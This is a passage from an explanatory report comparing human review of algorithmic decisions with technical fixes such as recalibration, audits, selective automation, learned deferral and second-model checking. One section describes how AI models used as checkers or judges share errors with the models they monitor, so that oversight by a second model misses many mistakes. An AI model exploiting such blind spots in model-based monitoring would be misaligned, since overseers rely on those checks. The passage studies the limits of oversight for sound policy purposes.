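These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

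Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most decisions that significantly affect people without human involvement, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Appeals become more important under these rules, because for many decisions nobody has to look at the case until someone complains.

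### Green's objection to human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green deliberately included ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment, so the counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide.

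He first argues that people are bad at what these policies require, citing research in which people struggled to judge an algorithm's accuracy and typically made its answers worse when they changed them. He also criticises the right to human review after a decision because it puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it, and because correction can be slow.

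The appeal figures and the Michigan case support his point about the burden, but his claim that human intervention is unlikely to improve decisions is less convincing for appeals. In much of the research he cites, people decided whether to accept an algorithm's prediction without hearing from a claimant who could explain what the algorithm had missed. An official who receives a missing payslip only needs to recognise that the tool's data were wrong, which doesn't require her to predict better than the tool.

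Green also argues that oversight makes a flawed tool seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in that case the court still has to decide whether it is good enough.

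Human oversight can also shift blame to the person with the least control. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed the investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies should be held accountable for putting the system into use.

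Green proposes that an agency justify a tool before adopting it. The agency would first have to show that the tool's purpose is acceptable, that the tool is accurate and fair enough for the decision, and that the decision doesn't depend too much on individual judgement. If people are to oversee the tool, the agency would have to test whether they can, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the tool could be used. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

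### Keeping the right and testing the reviewers

Review before launch can't replace appeals, because no council could have foreseen which payslip an Australian claimant would need. Green does not want to abolish human oversight, and his proposal is compatible with a right to appeal, as long as agencies can't use that right to excuse a bad tool.

Some reasons to keep the right to human review don't depend on accuracy. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) summarise legal arguments that human intervention protects people's dignity as well as correcting machine errors. They add that it matters particularly in public services, because people who dislike how the state treats them can't switch to another provider.

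In one study, 223 people read about a city that used either software alone or software with human involvement to find illegal holiday rentals. They rated the combination as more capable and more benevolent than software alone, and those who thought the decision-maker more capable also tended to think the process fairer. The findings do not show that human involvement improved the decisions. They also fit Green's warning, since people may trust a process more because it has a human reviewer, even if that reviewer corrects nothing.

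Before the EU adopted the AI Act, Walter recommended in The Parliament Magazine that the law admit that human oversight may not always work. He proposed that developers of high-risk systems run randomised trials to test whether reviewers could use good advice and reject bad advice. If a system showed biases that reviewers could not prevent, nobody should be allowed to use it in that form. The final Act requires effective oversight but not these trials.

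A trial by the developer would show how reviewers performed under conditions the developer chose. It would not show whether a benefits office gave reviewers enough time, or whether claimants understood their letters. An agency could investigate claimants' understanding by re-examining a random sample of unappealed decisions, as the inspector general did with insurers' refusals, and asking the people it had wrongly refused why they had not appealed.

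## Human review compared with technical ways of correcting a tool

An agency that finds mistakes in a tool's output has alternatives to having people catch them one at a time. It can correct the data and retrain the tool, adjust the scores, move the threshold at which a score leads to action, or compare outcomes across many cases. It can also have a second model check the first, send only uncertain cases to people, or let the tool decide every case with no override.

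### Correcting the data, the scores or the threshold

Sometimes only the data feed needs repair. In Allegheny, correcting the faulty query would have given every later family the right score. An agency has to retrain a tool when the fault is in the past cases the tool learned from. It corrects those records, refits the model and tests it on cases held back from training. It can also add information the old model lacked, such as a patient's medicines, if someone records them for every patient.

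More records won't help if they contain the same fault. In the pricing example by Chen and colleagues, the manager's cap can still help in that case because a few false records hardly affect her rule of thumb. Retraining can also leave a bias in place, as Amsterdam found.

Recalibration adjusts a tool's scores to match how often the outcome happens, without changing the model. Analysts can group past cases into narrow score bands and replace each score with the share of cases in its band where the outcome occurred. The ranking of cases stays mostly the same, so recalibration can't fix a tool that ranks the wrong families highest.

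An agency can also keep the scores and move the threshold, which can become necessary soon after a tool is introduced. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* that they ran Google's AI system for reading mammograms at 12 London screening sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold using data from 2016. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the researchers made the threshold stricter, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. It still ranked women with cancer above women without it as well as before. The researchers could find the problem from the recall rates alone because they had a target to compare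 them with.

Separate thresholds for different groups can reduce a systematic error. Suppose a lender's tool approves 80% of the men who would repay a loan but only 60% of the women who would. The lender could lower the threshold for women until the tool approved 80% of those who would repay, which would satisfy the measure called equal opportunity. The tool would then also approve more women who would default. Approving men and women equally often overall would generally require a different threshold. Someone has to choose between these measures, and an organisation that may not use gender in its decisions can't set separate thresholds for men and women.

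### Auditing outcomes

A statistical audit looks for systematic errors by comparing the outcomes of many cases, so its findings depend on how long the auditors wait for those outcomes. Kelly and colleagues also tested the system on the mammograms of 115,973 women whom five British services had screened in 2015 and 2016. The system detected 91% of the cancers that doctors found at that screening. When the researchers added cancers found over the following 39 months, its detection rate fell to 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader. Some of the later cancers may have been invisible at the first screening, but an auditor who stopped there could not have counted the ones that everybody missed.

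Even an audit of this size provides little information about small groups. The researchers found no systematic disparities between groups. But among the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the system's detection rate was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's. The interval ran from 16 points below to no difference. If cancer was as common in this group as in the whole sample, only about 20 of these women had it.

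Auditors also have to think of the right comparison. The system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of scanner and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model by the same manufacturer. An auditor who compared only ages and ethnic groups might never have noticed this difference.

### When a person's decision improves on the tool's

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) presents a method for choosing which cases a tool should decide alone. Two of the three researchers also worked on the radiology experiment. The paper considers decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The tool gives a calibrated probability, *x*, that the answer is yes, and *V*(*x*) is the chance that a person who sees *x* decides correctly.

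If *x* is 81% and nobody else is involved, answering yes will be right 81% of the time. If *x* is 24%, answering no will be right 76% of the time. The tool alone is therefore right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), the larger of the two numbers. An agency that wants as many correct decisions as possible should automate a case if

*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

A person who weighed all her information perfectly would never fall below this line, because she could copy the tool's answer whenever she had no better information. A real reviewer falls below it only if more than half of her overrides at that level of confidence are wrong, which is the override condition applied separately to each value of *x*.

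The method requires a designer to estimate only one curve, which relates a person's accuracy to the probability she sees. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the wording of that probability and the mixture of cases behind it do not affect her accuracy. For example, people shown a probability of 70% should do equally well whether the tool gave every case 70% or gave half of them 50% and half 90%. If this assumption holds, the curve predicts how accurate people would be under untried policies, including those that show people only part of the tool's information.

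### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve by asking 1,501 people online to judge 30 statements each. The statements came from a database built from Wikipedia, and about 65% were true. Participants saw a recalibrated estimate from GPT-4o, then a leading language model, of the probability that each statement was true. They could search the web, which GPT-4o could not. They earned a bonus for accuracy and learned the right answer after each statement.

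People were more accurate than the tool alone when it was unsure and less accurate when it was confident. At a stated probability of 57%, their estimated accuracy was 64%, 7 points above the tool's. At probabilities of 81% and 24%, their estimated accuracy was 79% and 73%, which is 2 and 3 points below the tool's, respectively. The best policy was therefore to automate decisions on statements with probabilities below 33% or above 69%.

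The curve also bent upwards, so people do better on average when they see each statement's own probability than when they see one average for a group of statements. It was therefore best to show the exact probability for any statement left to people.

In September 2024, the researchers tested five policies on about 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under every policy. The accuracy figures in the table include any statements that the tool decided.

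| Statements people decide | What people see | Accuracy | Prediction from the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those between 33% and 69% | The exact probability | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| Those between about 40% and 67% | Only that 57% of such statements are true | 74.7% | 74.8% |
| All | One of three averages: 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% | 73.2% |
| All | The exact probability | 72.3% | 73.5% |
| All | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 68.9% | 67.3% |

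GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time, so people who saw its assessment and decided everything themselves did no better than the tool. Selective automation did better than either. Showing people the tool's assessment of the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. A large gain was unlikely because the tool's assessments were least informative for those statements.

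If a person must decide every case, as the law often requires, the assessment is much more useful. It raised accuracy by 3.5 points compared with no assistance, and a simplified three-level version worked just as well.

The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people without assistance, who did better than the curve predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think the statements on which the tool was confident were also somewhat easier for people, which slightly violates their assumption.

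Participants were less accurate than they could have been mainly because they trusted their own evidence too much. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. The researchers estimate that eliminating this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while having participants weigh the tool's advice properly would have added only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier experiment showed no sign of overconfidence but gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. If so, a campaign to build trust in a tool would suit radiologists better than these participants.

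More elaborate ways of combining human and AI judgment could add little to the accuracy of selective automation. The researchers calculated that a formula making the best use of both GPT-4o's probability and each participant's own stated probability reached 75.3% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for selective automation.

### A stronger model

GPT-4o was already old when Agarwal and colleagues revised their paper, so they repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. Working alone with web access, Sol was right about 86.4% of the time. The best mixed policy would still leave 13.9% of statements to people but would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. With GPT-4o, on the same sample, the best policy would leave 45.5% of statements to people and raise accuracy by 2.3 points. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's assessment, accuracy would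 fall to 83%.

The calculation used no new participants and assumes that people respond to a probability stated by Sol as they did to one stated by GPT-4o. Even the gain of 0.4 points may be an overestimate. In 2024, participants could search the web and the tool could not, so they had information it lacked. Sol can also search, so it will often have found the same information they would.

The accuracy of the answer key also matters more as models improve. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

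These results come from members of the public doing one task. The statements were politically neutral, each had a known answer, and the researchers had calibrated the tool on the same collection of statements. Every mistake counted equally. A child protection agency could not draw the same curve from its own records, because it doesn't learn the outcome for many of the families it leaves alone. Its staff may also know things about a family that no search would find, which would raise *V*(*x*).

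A calibrated tool can still make a high-confidence error in a particular case. If Allegheny had automatically closed calls with low scores, it would have screened out the families whose scores the faulty query had lowered but whom workers still investigated.

### Selective automation in breast screening

Breast screening suits selective automation because few of the women screened have cancer. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a trial in Córdoba, Spain, in which AI labelled low-risk examinations normal without anyone reading them. Radiologists read the others twice, with AI support. This left radiologists with about a third of the examinations, Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

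According to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer, the radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower under this arrangement, and they found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 without it. They also recalled 14.8% more women, so the arrangement failed the trial's test that recalls should not rise by more than a set margin. The trial's design can't separate the effect of leaving out the low-risk examinations from that of helping radiologists with the rest. The extra detections probably came from the help, since an examination that the AI classifies as normal and nobody reads can't lead to a diagnosis.

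A hospital can avoid some of this work and still have a person look at every scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises MASAI, a randomised trial in which software assigned one radiologist to examinations of low or intermediate risk and two to those of high risk. Radiologists found more cancers with less work, and the recall rate stayed stable.

Other researchers have tried reversing the usual rule by giving the AI the final say in uncertain cases. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, this arrangement also did better than unaided radiologists. Uncertain cases should go to the tool or the person, whichever is better at them, and a hospital would have to measure that with its own readers.

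### Tools that learn when to defer

A rule based only on the tool's confidence treats all uncertain cases alike, although a reviewer may judge some of them well and others badly. Learned deferral trains the tool to predict, for each case, whether the reviewer is more likely to be right than the tool. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) traces the method to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues.

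*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) explains the usual way to train a tool to defer to a person. Each past case comes with the right answer and the answer a person gave. The tool learns a score for every possible answer and one for "defer". Training raises the score of the right answer in every case, and raises the "defer" score in cases that the person got right. For a new case, the tool chooses the option with the highest score. Ideally, it defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as its own best answer. If it is 70% sure of a diagnosis, it should pass the scan to a radiologist who is right on 80% of such scans but not to one who is right on 65%.

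Most versions of the method treat the person's accuracy as constant. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy women's mammograms in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Their own version therefore takes account of whether the person's recent answers were right. It outperformed the standard version in tests on ordinary photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. But it learns about the person only from cases that it has passed to her and that somebody later checked.

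The people in these tests were simulated. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used labels that real people had given to images, but added errors so that each simulated expert was good at different kinds of image. Unlike real people, simulated experts don't change their habits when they receive only the hard cases or see the tool's advice. If Agarwal and colleagues had relied on participants' unaided accuracy, as many deferral methods do, they would have predicted 61% accuracy on the statements that the tool rated as probably false. Participants who knew of this rating reached 73%.

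*Should I stay or should I show?* proposes leaving every decision to a person and training the system to choose what information she sees. This keeps a person responsible for each case, but she can't notice a fault in information that the system has withheld.

### Models that check other models

A second model could replace the human reviewer and check every case without fatigue, but this works only if the two models make different mistakes. The evidence so far suggests that they often make the same ones.

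*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model to mark another's answers, it accepted mistakes it would have made itself, and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models.

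Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of one set of 400 pairs. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. By the researchers' measure, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

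Suppose that a tool and a second model used to check it are each right in 92% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. If their errors were unrelated, the checker would disagree with the tool on about 74 of its 80 mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, it would disagree on only about 32 of them. It would also disagree with about 32 of the tool's right answers, so replacing the tool's answer whenever they disagreed would not improve accuracy. If a person examined the disagreements instead, she would have about 65 cases to review, but she would not see the other 48 mistakes.

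Choosing a different kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically for making decisions made errors in the same places, and that passing cases from one kind to the other brought only small gains. Hossain and colleagues got more varied errors by adding weaker models to three leading ones, but a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

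Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since good models will all appear wrong when the official answer is wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of cases with trusted answers before relying on agreement between models. Somebody has to supply those answers, which for many official decisions means investigating the cases properly.

Shared errors may also leave an applicant whom one firm's model wrongly rejects without a second chance at other firms. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not every exclusion was necessarily a mistake.

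A person and a model seem to share fewer mistakes than two people do, at least in breast screening. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second human reader with Google's system. Together, the person and the system found 231 cancers that two people had missed, but missed 40 that the two people had found. Disagreements also became more common, and settling them took 60% more readings.

In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI model checks radiologists' decisions. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output, and a third settles any disagreement. If they decide against recalling a woman whom the AI flagged for recall, two or three senior colleagues review the mammogram again. The first readers can't defer to the AI because they haven't seen its output, and the senior readers know which area of the scan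 to examine.

### Which methods can replace people

The table sets these methods beside the human ones.

| Method | Errors it can reveal or correct | What it needs | When it acts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Wrong inputs, missed circumstances | Independent facts, time, authority | Before the decision takes effect | She accepts plausible mistakes or rejects right outputs |
| Appeal | Wrong inputs, missed circumstances | Notice, reasons, a fresh look at the case | After the decision | Most people don't appeal |
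| Stakeholder deliberation | Wrong objectives, some systematic errors | Test results and the power to change or stop the tool | Before launch or at a later review | Participants share a blind spot or nobody acts on their advice |
| Data repair and retraining | Wrong inputs at their source, some systematic errors, and missed circumstances if someone records the missing fact | Somebody who has found the fault, and sound records | For all later cases | The new model keeps the old bias |
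| Recalibration and new thresholds | Systematic errors in the level of scores | Known outcomes or a target rate, and a fairness measure | After enough cases: two weeks for recall rates in London | The ranking stays wrong, or conditions change again |
| Statistical audit | Systematic errors | Outcomes, and a choice of groups to compare | After months or years | Groups are too small or outcomes go unrecorded |
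| Second model | Misread facts, and wrong inputs if it has other records | Different errors from the first model's, and trusted answers to test this | At once | Both models make the same mistake |
| Selective automation and learned deferral | None directly, but people may catch wrong inputs and missed circumstances in the cases they receive | Calibrated scores and a record of people's accuracy | At once | Confident mistakes never reach a person |
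| Full automation | None | A tool that is more accurate than people using it | At once | Every mistake takes effect |

When the same input is repeatedly wrong, repairing the data is often better than reviewing the decisions, since one correction makes thousands of overrides unnecessary. Selective automation can replace reviewers where they would do more harm than good. A second model can take over part of a reviewer's work if tests show that it catches mistakes the first one makes. In all three cases, the organisation already knows what counts as a right answer and needs a more reliable way to reach it.

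None of the technical methods can reveal a wrong objective, because each takes the tool's target as given. Recalibrating Allegheny's model would make its scores match the rate of removals more closely, whether or not officials were removing the right children. An audit has the same limit, and the auditor must also choose a measure of fairness. If families in two groups face removal at different rates, an imperfect tool generally can't give its scores the same meaning in both groups and also make false alarms equally common in both. The county can calculate the tradeoff between these two goals, but people have to decide which matters more.

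Technical methods are also limited when a tool's data leaves out relevant circumstances. A tool can be trained to use a new kind of fact once people have recorded it in enough cases, but it can't get an account of yesterday's events from a caller. Its score may not show that information is missing. If a low-risk family's situation changed last week, the score will stay low and the case will look like one the tool can safely decide.

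Selective automation therefore still needs people to review some of the cases that the tool decides. If staff never see the cases in which the tool is confident, the agency has no evidence that it still does better than they would. The agency could send a random sample of these cases to reviewers without showing them the tool's answer. If the tool is wrong in 2% of them, a sample of 500 would contain about ten mistakes. The reviewers would need to open the original file or speak to the family, because someone who sees only the tool's inputs is likely to miss the same facts that the tool missed.
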